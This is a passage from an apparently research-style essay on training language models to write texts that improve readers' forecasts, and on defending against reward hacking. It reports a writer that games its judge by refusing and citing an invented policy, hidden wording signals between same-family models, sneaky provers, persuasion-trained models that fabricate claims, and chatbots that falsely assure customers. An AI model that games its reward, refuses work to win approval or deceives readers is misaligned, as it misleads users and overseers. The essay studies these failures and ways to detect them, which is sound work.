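When training used other judges, which reasoned in writing before giving a score, the gold standard's score kept rising. But when the researchers read the responses, they found that a writer based on Llama 3.1 8B was tricking the gold standard. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, marked the end of its response, added a note praising the refusal, and cited an invented policy that forbade such essays. It used this strategy consistently in the 100 responses they inspected. The trick still worked after the researchers rewrote the gold standard's instructions to target it.

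The trick also worked on a different judge with a different set of requests. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this writer's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. That placed the writer, a small Llama model, above Gemini 2.5. So a second model may miss the same things as the first, even if it is larger and had no part in training.

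A judge's agreement with the gold standard on ordinary text was also a poor guide to how well training against it would work. The 14-billion-parameter judge that scored without reasoning first agreed with the gold standard slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect). Yet the gold standard's score collapsed in training with the larger judge and rose with the smaller one. A developer who chose a simulated reader by its accuracy on existing texts could likewise pick one that the trained model learns to exploit.

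A reward based on forecasts is harder to inflate than a quality score because it depends on the actual outcome. Suppose the writer's and reader's combined knowledge makes an answer 80% likely. On new questions of this kind, no phrasing can raise the average log score above −0.50, as long as the forecast's probabilities add up to 1. A phrase that made the reader certain of whatever the text claimed would lose more on the wrong claims than it gained on the right ones. But the writer can still learn to convey its beliefs in a way that informs the simulated reader but not people.

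### Six failures and how to detect them

The simplest failure occurs when the simulated reader interprets a phrase differently than people do. Suppose the simulated reader takes "I'm inclined to think" to mean 90%, while people take it to mean 60%. If the writer is right 90% of the time when it uses the phrase, the simulated reader's average log score is −0.33 and people's is −0.55. A warning sign is that the training score keeps rising after a different reader's score has levelled off. Developers can ask for percentages instead of such phrases, or train with readers that interpret hedges differently.

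A bare answer can be a poor text even if it misleads nobody. It earns the same reward as a well-supported answer that leads to the same forecast, but it doesn't help the reader spot the writer's mistakes or judge the next case alone. Forbidding verdicts doesn't fully solve this, because wording can still hint at one, as HD-RL's lists may do. For example, Shu and colleagues discuss an AI-written post that contains the words "pumped but pretty nervous too". A list could describe these words as a neatly balanced contrast, which suggests an AI author, or as informal emotive language, which suggests a person. To detect the problem, developers can give readers texts that argue for wrong answers. If readers follow these as readily as texts that argue for right answers, they are following verdicts rather than evaluating evidence.

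Vague claims are safe when a score counts true statements, and they may explain some of the accuracy that Band and colleagues found in biographies. Their trained writer gave only 75% confidence to the claim that Rory Byrne had been a chief designer for Formula 1 teams like Ferrari and McLaren. It was "certain" that he had had a profound impact on Formula 1 cars, a claim that gives the reader almost no information. Scoring a reader's forecast neither rewards nor penalizes such a sentence. The sign of this problem is that nearly all of a text's claims pass a fact-check, but its readers answer questions no better than people who read nothing. The remedy is to ask questions that require the missing detail.

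Training questions can also be too predictable. If every training question about a drug concerned alcohol, the writer could learn to put a sentence about alcohol in every text and neglect other dangers. Its score would then drop on questions written by someone who hadn't seen the training set. Holding out whole types of question reveals this better than holding out individual questions at random, because those follow the same pattern as the training questions. Drawing the training questions from several sources makes the pattern harder to learn.

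If the simulated reader already gives the right answer 95% of the time without the text, an uninformative text earns nearly the same reward as an excellent one. Developers can test for this by scoring the reader with no text, and again with a text written for another question. They can then drop the questions that the reader answers well without a text, or use a reader that knows less. Instructing the reader to ignore its prior knowledge may not be enough, as LACIE found.

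Finally, wording can carry information to a model without people noticing. This is more likely when the writer and the reader come from the same model, because they probably associate similar things with the same words. HD-RL has this weakness, as both its writer and the frozen part of its simulated reader started as Qwen 3.6 27B. To check for this, developers can have another model paraphrase the texts. If the simulated reader's score drops and people's scores don't, the reward depended on something in the wording that people weren't using. Paraphrasing every text before the simulated reader sees it should make it harder for the writer to learn these hidden signals, though it may also alter carefully chosen hedges.

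### KL and length penalties

The writer that best trades reward against a KL penalty gives each text the probability

$$\pi(z) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(z)\, e^{r(z)/\beta}.$$

Applied to the example of the misread phrase, this gives the following results.

| KL weight $\beta$ | Share of texts with the misread phrase | Average real advantage of the other texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 99% | 0.09 |
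| 0.1 | 20% | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 2% | 0.02 |

A penalty large enough to suppress the phrase also removes most of the real improvement. The penalty limits how far the writer moves from the starting model, whether the change is a better explanation or a trick. It works best when tricks are very rare in the starting model's texts or gain little reward.

The evidence for relying on a KL penalty is weak. Liu and colleagues found that adding one did not prevent reward hacking against the judges that scored immediately. Shu and colleagues used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04 and a length penalty, but they didn't test training without either.

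Length penalties address only one feature of the text. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length correction did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. For explanations, a penalty per word could also push the writer towards hints, because a hint is shorter than an argument.

### Ensembles of readers

Averaging over several simulated readers helps if they make different mistakes. In the first example, five readers with independent errors would reduce the standard deviation of the error from 0.08 to 0.036. The chosen text's real advantage would then be 74% of its simulated advantage, up from 36% with one reader. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the share would be only 40%.

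HD-RL's ensemble is probably closer to the second case. Its five networks start from different random values and are trained on the data in different orders, but they all take the same numbers from one frozen model as input. If that model represents two lists in nearly the same way, all five will miss the difference. Shu and colleagues don't compare the ensemble with a single network, so the benefit of using five is unknown.

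Readers built from different models should share fewer mistakes, but the invented-policy trick worked on a Qwen judge, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Agreement between readers is therefore not strong evidence that a text is good, though disagreement is a useful warning.

### Prover-verifier games

In a prover-verifier game, a reader learns to resist texts written to fool it. Anil and co-authors proposed the idea for neural networks in 2021. Kirchner and Chen applied it to grade-school mathematics, with GPT-4-family models as the prover, which writes solutions, and as a smaller verifier, which scores them:

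1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, restart both models from their original state, and repeat the process.

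The game aims for completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including ones written to deceive it. Real models achieve both only approximately.

Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find convincing errors, and its errors became subtler. The researchers gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. As the rounds went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they were as accurate on these as on the starting model's solutions, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than a prover trained on correctness alone.

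This suggests that a small model can stand in for a person with little time, at least in elementary mathematics. The game worked when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's computing power. At 1/10,000, training was unstable and the solutions were hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round, and the solutions were again hard to follow, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a similar model. Kirchner and Chen caution that poorly chosen training settings might explain the failures at both extremes.

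They also tested a setup in which the verifier keeps changing but the prover has no assigned role. The prover maximised the verifier's score until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct, and the verifier then learned from the failures. Over-optimisation generally took longer to appear in later rounds. But people became no better at judging the solutions in a pilot study, which the researchers say had design flaws. So retraining a simulated reader on a writer's tricks can make it harder to fool without making the texts clearer to people.

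The main drawback is lower accuracy. Kim and Lee put the loss in the original experiment at about 20 percentage points, from 80% to 60%. With their own method, which translates a fixed solver's solutions, accuracy barely changed. The solver, based on Llama 2 7B, got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9%. A prover trained in the ordinary game got 22.3%, though part of that gap may be because it couldn't reason privately before writing its proof. Kim and Lee noticed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but they didn't test them on people.

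The same idea could reduce the reward for bare answers when the reader gives forecasts. Suppose a helpful writer and a sneaky one each write half the texts for a set of yes-or-no questions. The helpful writer is right 90% of the time, and the sneaky one always argues for the wrong answer. A bare answer is then right only 45% of the time, so a reader trained on these texts should give it a 45% probability of being right. If the helpful writer adds evidence that the sneaky writer can't imitate, the reader can raise that probability to 90%. This raises the helpful writer's expected log score from −0.78 to −0.33, so the helpful writer has a strong incentive to supply the evidence.

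To catch misleading text, the simulated reader needs evidence it can check. An arithmetic error is visible on the page, but an invented fact about a drug may look just like a real one. For factual questions, the reader would probably need access to sources, and checking them would take time and money. In the original game, the verifier also needed problems with known answers.

Later research has also looked at the checker. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that most work of this kind either uses checking only as a training tool or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. It models a person who may wrongly accept or wrongly reject an answer, and bounds the two kinds of error separately. It also describes self-proving models (Amit and co-authors, 2025), whose answers must pass a fixed, manually specified verifier each time someone uses the model. A fixed verifier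 has no learned quirks to exploit, but it is hard to imagine one for a clinical note.

### Fresh human data

Defences based on models can all fail in the same direction, so developers need people to read some of the texts that the writer produces during training. For example, they could pause training periodically and collect 400 decisions from human readers. If the simulated reader predicts that people will be right 75% of the time but they are right only 65% of the time, the difference is about four times its standard error and is unlikely to be due to chance. The developers could then refit the reader on the new decisions or return to an earlier version of the writer.

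Shu and colleagues had most of what such a check needs. Before statistical adjustment, people using HD-RL's final lists were right 65.6% of the time. The paper doesn't give the simulated reader's prediction for the same lists, so the gap between predicted and actual accuracy can't be measured directly. The researchers also didn't refit the simulated reader during training, so we don't know whether refitting would have improved the result.

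One advantage of retraining on human data over the changing verifier in the mathematics experiment is that the new labels record how people respond. Retraining also needs varied texts. If the writer has settled on one style, the new decisions will show how well that style works but little about what would work better. Some of the new texts should therefore come from other models or earlier versions of the writer.

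### Prompt optimisation as a check

Reinforcement learning stores what a writer has learned in its parameters, where developers can't read it. Prompt optimisation changes only the writer's instructions. GEPA, one such method, has a language model repeatedly rewrite the instructions and keeps the versions that earn more reward. If the reward favours a trick, the rewritten instructions will usually have to describe it.

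Researchers have tested this on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, simulated users described mistaken or speculative ideas, and the model earned more reward for agreeing with users who tended to trust AI advice. The resulting instructions were to check each user's history, confirm the suspicions of trusting users, and correct sceptical users. Across the three tasks, most instructions that led to frequent hacking also described it. Models that learned to hack at similar rates through reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. When another model removed the exploitative instructions, hacking generally decreased and real performance improved.

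A developer could run the same check against a simulated reader before starting reinforcement learning. If the optimised instructions for an authorship task told the writer to use the word "balanced" whenever it suspected the author was an AI system, the developer would know that the reader responds to hints and could change the reader or the questions before paying for the full training run.

The check can miss tricks. On two of the three tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning may find tricks that don't appear in the instructions. The instructions may also omit a trick that the writer already uses without being told to. Removing the main description of a trick sometimes left other instructions that indirectly encouraged it. None of the three tasks had a reader making forecasts, and signals that depend on subtle wording may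 be especially hard to put into an instruction.

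## When the text persuades instead of informing

Some texts mislead people and the simulated reader in the same way, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the problem. One simple argument is that training on accuracy makes such texts unlikely, because the writer's reward rises only when the reader's forecast fits the outcome better. The writer would therefore gain nothing by leaving the reader with a false belief.

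### Why a reward for accuracy should discourage manipulation

Bayesian persuasion, an economic model that Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011, covers the opposite case, in which whoever supplies the information wants the recipient to take a particular action. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) describes it as a game. A sender publicly commits to a rule that determines which message to send in each state of the world. The receiver knows the rule, updates her beliefs correctly after each message, and takes the action that is best for her.

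Suppose a drug company earns money each time a doctor prescribes its drug for condition A. 30% of her patients have A, and she prescribes the drug if the probability of A is at least 50%. Without a test she never prescribes it, and with a perfect test she prescribes it to 30% of patients. The company earns more by supplying a test that comes back positive for everyone with A and for three in seven of the others. The test is positive for $0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7} = 60\%$ of patients. Half of these have A, so the doctor prescribes the drug to all of them. Her 50% estimate is correct, but she can't tell from the test which of them have A.

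Let $\mu$ be the receiver's belief after a message, $\mu_0$ her belief beforehand, and $\hat v(\mu)$ the sender's expected payoff when she holds belief $\mu$. A receiver who updates correctly can't be wrong on average, so the sender's problem is

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}[\hat v(\mu)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\mu] = \mu_0 .$$

The company's payoff jumps from 0 to 1 when a belief reaches 50%, so it does best by bringing as many beliefs as possible to exactly 50%. For a writer trained on the log score, the payoff is $\hat v(\mu) = \mu\log\mu + (1-\mu)\log(1-\mu)$. This function is convex, so spreading beliefs out towards 0 and 1 always raises the average payoff, which makes full disclosure the writer's best policy. In the example, the average payoff is −0.61 with no test, −0.42 with the company's test, and 0 with a perfect test.

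The argument holds only if developers know the true outcomes, the reader updates its beliefs well, and the scored questions cover everything that matters in the text.

### A reader who discounts the text

Suppose a reader halves the log-odds of any probability in the text, where the log-odds of $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Because the score is proper, a writer that believes an event is 80% likely wants this reader to forecast 80%. It should therefore state a probability $s$ for which

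$$\tfrac12 \log\frac{s}{1-s} = \log\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \log 4,$$

which gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. The table shows expected log scores for this reader and for one who takes the text literally.

| Probability in the text | Discounting reader's forecast | Score | Trusting reader's forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67% | −0.544 | 80% | −0.500 |
| 85% | 70% | −0.524 | 85% | −0.509 |
| 94% | 80% | −0.500 | 94% | −0.615 |

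Exaggerating helps the discounting reader by 0.044 and hurts the trusting reader by 0.115. If the two kinds are equally common, the best single number to state is about 85%, which leaves the discounting reader too cautious and the trusting reader too confident. Developers could limit exaggeration by including a simulated reader who takes every number literally, even if few real readers do.

The problem can also get worse over time, because people who notice the exaggeration will discount the text more heavily. If they started dividing the stated log-odds by three, the retrained writer would have to state 98% to bring them to 80%, which would mislead newcomers even more.

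Real readers may err in both directions. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) trains a language model to imitate readers who follow a formula by the economist David Grether. In terms of odds, the formula is

$$\text{new odds} = (\text{strength of the evidence})^a \times (\text{old odds})^b .$$

A reader with $a = b = 1$ updates correctly, and the reader who halves log-odds has $a = 0.5$ and starts from even odds. The paper draws both weights from the range 0.5 to 1.5. If readers started from even odds and their values of $a$ were spread evenly over that range, a writer with an 80% belief would do best to state about 79%, because underreaction and overreaction would nearly cancel. A varied set of simulated readers could therefore keep the writer fairly honest, but only if real readers vary in the same way. If most people discount advice,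 a simulated reader fitted to people will reward exaggeration.

### Overconfident advice that improved decisions

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) reports such a case. Participants judged which period a painting came from, which city a photograph showed, whether a comment was sarcastic, or what a person's income level was. They then saw advice with a confidence level and could revise their answer. The researchers presented the advice as coming from an AI system, though they had made it by averaging earlier participants' answers. The advice was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated.

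People changed their answers only about half the time. The researchers trained one small network to predict whether a person would respond to the advice and another to predict by how much. They then looked for a way of restating the advice that would give these simulated people the best log score. If the original log-odds in favour of the recommended answer were $A$, the restated confidence was

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha A + \beta)}} .$$

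This is close to the training loop for a writer, except that only two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, can change. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ leaves the advice unchanged, while $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0$ raises 80% to 94%. The fitted version had a large $\beta$, so even the most doubtful advice looked fairly confident.

In a test on new participants in the United States, with 50 people per task, the exaggerated advice improved final accuracy on nearly all tasks. When the researchers repeated two of the tasks in Britain, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on cities, or 5.2 overall. The improvement across both countries was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

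These conditions favoured exaggeration. The advice was right on 90% of the paintings and 87% of the cities, while people alone had managed 64% and 71%, so almost any push towards the advice would have helped. Participants also never learned which answers were right, so they couldn't notice that the confidence was inflated. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use.

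*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), by contrast, cites several studies in which AI systems that honestly disclosed their uncertainty helped people decide when to rely on them. Both findings can be true, because honest confidence can be better than none, and exaggerated confidence can be better still for people who discount it. An experiment that gave people feedback over several weeks would show whether exaggeration still helps once they can check the advice.

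### Harm on questions that nobody scores

The third premise fails when a text affects beliefs that no training question measures. Suppose a drug has a 90% chance of lowering a patient's blood pressure and a 20% chance of making the patient dizzy. After reading a balanced text, a cautious reader estimates these chances at 75% and 20%. After reading a text that reports only successes, the same reader estimates them at 90% and 5%. The one-sided text scores 0.07 better on the benefit and 0.14 worse on the side effect. Training therefore favors the one-sided text if the questions cover only blood pressure, but favors the balanced text if they cover both effects equally often.

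A confident tone or an emotional appeal can cause the same problem. A frightening story about a stroke may correct a complacent patient's low estimate of the risk but also make the patient afraid of harmless exercise. An authoritative tone may help readers accept the correct answer to the scored question but also lead them to accept an unsupported remark in the next paragraph.

*Beyond Turing Test* (Takayanagi, Takamura and colleagues, 2024) measured how one-sided texts affect investors. Five financial professionals and eight finance students read a neutral summary of a company's earnings call and predicted whether its share price would rise or fall over three days. They then read a one-sided analysis by either a professional analyst or GPT-4 and could change their prediction. Accuracy fell from about 61% to about 45% in both groups.

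Even the professionals changed their predictions more often when GPT-4 wrote as a promoter with a stronger stance. They did so after 32% of the positive texts and 36% of the negative ones, compared with 14% and 17% when it wrote an ordinary analysis.

This was a small study, and its 75 cases weren't typical because Takayanagi and colleagues kept only those in which the analysis changed a forecasting model's prediction. The accuracy figures also combine results for the analysts' reports and GPT-4's texts. Still, the results show that expertise didn't protect these readers from a one-sided text.

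Checking that each sentence is true wouldn't stop a text from misleading its readers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues that reward hacking makes language models indifferent to the truth, and one of the resulting faults it lists is paltering, or misleading people with true statements. For example, a text might report only a drug's successes. To catch this, developers would need to ask the simulated readers questions about what the text leaves out.

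### Models trained to move readers

A model trained to help readers make accurate decisions has to learn what changes their minds, and someone could later use that skill for another purpose. Experiments that reward persuasion directly show that reinforcement learning can easily teach it.

Cheng and You trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to persuade a simulated reader to support claims on controversial topics. The reader was another model, Llama-3.1-8B, which rated each claim on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. The reward was how far the rating moved towards support. The table shows the average movement after three rounds of conversation, including results for two readers not used in training.

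| Reader | Before training | After training with PPO | After training with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Some of the skill carried over to the other readers, so the persuader hadn't only learned the quirks of one model. However, the improvements were small, and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 moved the Llama reader by 1.27 points with no such training. The study also recruited 45 participants, who judged the model reader's changes of position in 149 conversations to be reasonable on the whole. It didn't try to persuade people.

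*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) shows that such a reward can make models less honest. Training two Qwen3 models with a reader that was slow to change its mind raised the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8-billion-parameter model. In test games based on Old Bailey cases, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. The models also used more coercive language, urging the reader to update its belief. The behaviour appeared in settings outside the training data as well.

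After 100 steps, the model used false information in 73% of cases when trained with a neutral reader and in nearly all cases when trained with the stubborn one. This suggests a further danger in training with readers who discount what they read, because inventing evidence may be the easiest way to persuade them. A reward for accuracy would limit the damage by penalizing evidence invented for a false conclusion, but it could still reward evidence invented for a true one.

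None of these experiments trained a writer on accuracy and then gave it another goal. Developers could test this by asking a writer, before and after accuracy training, to argue for assigned conclusions, half of them false. If the trained writer moved readers further towards the false conclusions, it would have gained a skill that others could misuse.

### How far AI text sways people

The largest studies of AI persuasion concern political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 issues with 76,977 participants. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts made them up to 27% more persuasive. These methods had more effect than personalising the message or using a larger model, and they worked by helping the models find and use more information. The study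 also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that raised persuasiveness systematically lowered factual accuracy.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or a model, and rated it again. The models shifted opinion by 8.2 percentage points more than ordinary people did. They also beat the winners of an online persuasion tournament by 5.6 points and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare for about eight hours.

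Much of the advantage came from how fast the models supplied information. They wrote 294 words per reply on average, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI (difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). In a separate experiment on donations to Save the Children, AI raised more than three times as much as professional canvassers.

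These studies show that long texts full of claims can move people a great deal. Few readers could check so many claims in a short conversation. A length limit reduces the persuasive effect, but the restricted model still shifted opinions by roughly 10 points more than a conversation about an unrelated topic did. The studies measured agreement or giving, and most policy proposals have no true answer to score, so the results don't show that training on a reader's accuracy makes a model deceptive.

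### When approval stands in for the outcome

When developers don't know the true outcome, they may have to rely on someone's judgement of the text. Wen and colleagues studied how this can go wrong in the experiment described earlier, where approval rose but correctness barely changed. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long passage, and 10 programming students ten minutes to judge a program. The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs.

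| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model fitted to human judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, and its incorrect programs often passed every test the human judges wrote.

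Other researchers later examined the code and found serious problems with the set-up. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training program cut them to 482, so in most cases the writer didn't have the information needed to determine the right answer. The reward models received none of the passage. In a rerun of one of the question-answering experiments, the trained model picked the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. About 30% of the programming problems were also cut short.

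The critics then repeated that experiment with the full passages, a model that could read longer texts, and instructions to reason before answering. This time, accuracy rose with the reward. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text alone therefore doesn't explain the original fall in accuracy. The critics tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human judges.

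Wen and colleagues replied that training software commonly cuts long inputs. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document, and they stand by their claim that the deception was unintended.

The criticism greatly weakens the experiment as evidence about ordinary approval training. But people did accept more wrong answers from these models, so the experiment is still a warning about what can happen when the writer doesn't know the answer and the judge can't check it. The judge then approves whichever argument sounds best. Scoring the reader's forecast against a known outcome rewards the writer for admitting ignorance instead. If two answers are equally likely, the average log score is −0.69 when the writer admits ignorance and the reader stays at 50%, and −1.52 when the text leaves the reader 95% sure of either answer.

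### Simulating the outcome before asking for approval

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to supply the missing outcome with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*). A simulated user talks to a chatbot and makes a decision, such as buying a television. A model then simulates what happens next, and the user rates the conversation after seeing the result.

Let $a_z$ be the user's decision after reading text $z$, and $U(s,a_z)$ its value if the true state of the world is $s$. In simplified form, the ratings before and after the outcome reflect

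$$\sum_s b_z(s)\,U(s,a_z) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_s P(s)\,U(s,a_z),$$

where $b_z$ is the user's belief after reading the text and $P$ is the simulating model's belief. A chatbot can raise the first sum by making the user too optimistic. It can raise the second only by changing the decision, because the simulating model doesn't base its beliefs on the text. The simulation may still be wrong, but the chatbot gains nothing by hiding the truth from the user.

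The main experiments used an imaginary shop. The chatbot knew each product's features, and the user had to ask about them. Llama-3.1-70B played the user and simulated the outcomes. When the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell. In one example, it falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. The version trained with hindsight said that none of the televisions had it.

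Liang and colleagues then tested chatbots based on Llama-3-8B with 200 people across ten shopping scenarios. They scored a purchase that didn't meet the requirement as −1 and no purchase as 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
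| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People were almost equally satisfied with the two chatbots at first, so a developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have missed a large difference in the results. Training on the shop alone also improved the hindsight version's average score on a hallucination test from 0.44 to 0.50, while the approval-trained version's score fell slightly to 0.43.

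The shop was easy to simulate because a table of product features settled whether a purchase met the customer's needs. The effects of a medical treatment or a change of career are much harder to simulate, and a chatbot trained on a mistaken simulation would learn to give sincere but bad advice. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with several stages will need more elaborate simulations. Also, people in the test who bought nothing learned nothing more before giving their rating, so anyone the chatbot had talked out of a good purchase had no reason to lower it. Training with the same limited hindsight could make a chatbot too discouraging.

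If the true outcome is available, scoring the reader's forecast against it is simpler and avoids the simulation's errors. Simulated hindsight is more useful when developers have a good model of what follows from a decision but can't wait for the real result.

### Debate and informative helpers

Debate is meant to correct one-sided texts by having two writers argue opposite sides to a judge, and it doesn't require either writer to want the judge to be accurate. Suppose three facts bear on whether a patient has condition A, and the starting odds are even. One fact multiplies the odds by four, another doubles them, and the third halves them. A writer arguing for A mentions only the first two, which leaves the judge at odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. The opposing writer has a reason to mention the third, which brings the judge to 4 to 1, the correct 80%.

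This works only if the judge can check the facts. If the opposing writer also invents a fact that halves the odds, the judge ends at 67%. Models fabricate more when trained to persuade, which makes this a serious concern. Unequal skill is another problem. The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each side should have the same word limit, because a writer that can supply more information may win with the weaker case.

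Wen and colleagues cite an experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which debates between more persuasive models led judges to more truthful answers. Those judges had several kinds of information for assessing the arguments, while the reward models that Wen and colleagues used received a single argument and no passage to check it against. The contrast supports using debate when judges can verify the evidence, but the experiments differ in too many ways to show how much having an opposing writer helped.

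Debate still trains each writer to be convincing. A writer arguing for a drug has no reason to mention an interaction that the patient could avoid by changing the dose, since the opponent might use it against the drug. One proposal therefore divides the work between two models. The first suggests options but never communicates with the judge, and the second explains the options without having to defend any of them.

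It is difficult to choose a reward for the helper that explains. If the judge rates how insightful the explanation was, the helper learns to make people feel informed. If the reward is the accuracy of the judge's forecasts, the helper is a writer trained by the method described here, so its training also requires questions with known outcomes. The helper could also earn more reward by steering the judge towards easy questions, so developers would have to choose the questions before it writes anything.

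Debate has an advantage when no outcome is available, because the judge's verdict can serve as the reward. When outcomes are available, a helper rewarded for accurate forecasts seems the better choice, since it has no side to defend. To compare the two directly, researchers could give human judges the same cases with either a debate or a helper's explanation, then score the judges' answers to the disputed question and to other questions that neither text was written to answer.

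## Testing the trained model on people and unfamiliar readers

The training score shows only that a writer helps the simulated reader it trained with. To learn whether its texts help anyone else, developers need to test it on new questions and with other readers, and make comparisons that rule out simpler explanations for an improvement.

### The comparison arms

A full test has four arms, each a group of readers who all receive the same kind of help, and a fifth arm in which the model answers alone.

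| Arm | What comparing it with the trained text can rule out |
|---|---|
| No text | People would have done as well without help |
| A bare answer with a probability | The text helps only by passing on the model's verdict |
| The untrained model's text | Training made no difference |
| The trained model's text | (the text under test) |
| The model deciding alone | The reader adds nothing to the model's own judgement |

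Suppose readers are right 55% of the time with no text, 58% with the untrained model's text and 64% with the trained model's text. Training seems to have helped, but if readers reach 68% when they see only the model's answer, stated as a probability, the developers should probably show them that instead, unless the text has another benefit, such as helping people judge later cases alone. If the model alone is right 75% of the time, leaving the decision to a person lowers accuracy, so the developers would need another reason to do it.

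For a fair comparison, the confidence shown with the bare answer should be corrected using a separate set of questions. If the model's "90%" answers are right only 70% of the time on those questions, readers should see 70%. The untrained model should also get the same instructions and length limit as the trained one.

The test by Shu and colleagues also had no arm with text from the original Qwen model, so it can't show whether HD-RL's lists were better than that model's.

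### Running the test

1. Freeze the writer and write down, before collecting any data, which comparison will decide whether training worked.
2. Choose new questions that readers can't look up. Half should resemble the training questions, and half should be of types the writer never trained on.
3. Have each writer produce one text per question, and use every text, including the poor ones.
4. Assign readers to arms at random, and give every arm the same questions.
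5. Ask each reader for a forecast and a choice, show the text, and ask again. Readers in the no-text arm also answer twice, with a pause of similar length.
6. Ask one more question on the same topic that the text wasn't written to answer.
7. Keep the correct answers hidden until the end, and report how many people left each arm early.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) used the before-and-after format in step 5 to study how people use advice from language models, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used it with a model as the reader. The first answer shows how a reader would have answered without the text, so the developers can see when the text changed a right answer to a wrong one. But people who have already committed to an answer may use the text differently. Letting a random quarter of readers skip the first answer would show whether this matters.

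### Readers unlike the one used in training

Testing on model readers is cheaper than testing on people, so it should come first. If the trained model's text helps the training reader much more than it helps readers from other model families, the model has probably learned that reader's quirks.

Tests with model readers also need a control condition in which the readers don't see the text. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict a text classifier's outputs, such as the profession it would assign to a biography. The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so a reader who always gave the true label would score 50%. Readers who saw only the task description and the class names scored above 70% on several datasets, and adding explanations of the classifier changed few of their predictions.

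Readers sometimes did as well with poor explanations as with good ones. For a set of three medical professions, one method described "dentist" with words such as "Professor" and "Faculty", while another used "D.D.S." and "teeth". Readers averaged 71.2% with both. None of the readers had more than 15 billion parameters or reasoned before answering, so stronger models might make more use of an explanation.

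The researchers also tried hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_0" so that readers couldn't solve the task directly. The highest-scoring "explanation" then just revealed which name belonged to which label. In a test of a writer, a bare-answer arm guards against the same problem by showing how much a reader can gain from a text without evidence.

Models are also unreliable substitutes for people. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related question, with and without seeing its explanation. A language model predicting answers to the same questions agreed with people only about 60% of the time. Across the wider experiment, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, compared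 with 2 for people.

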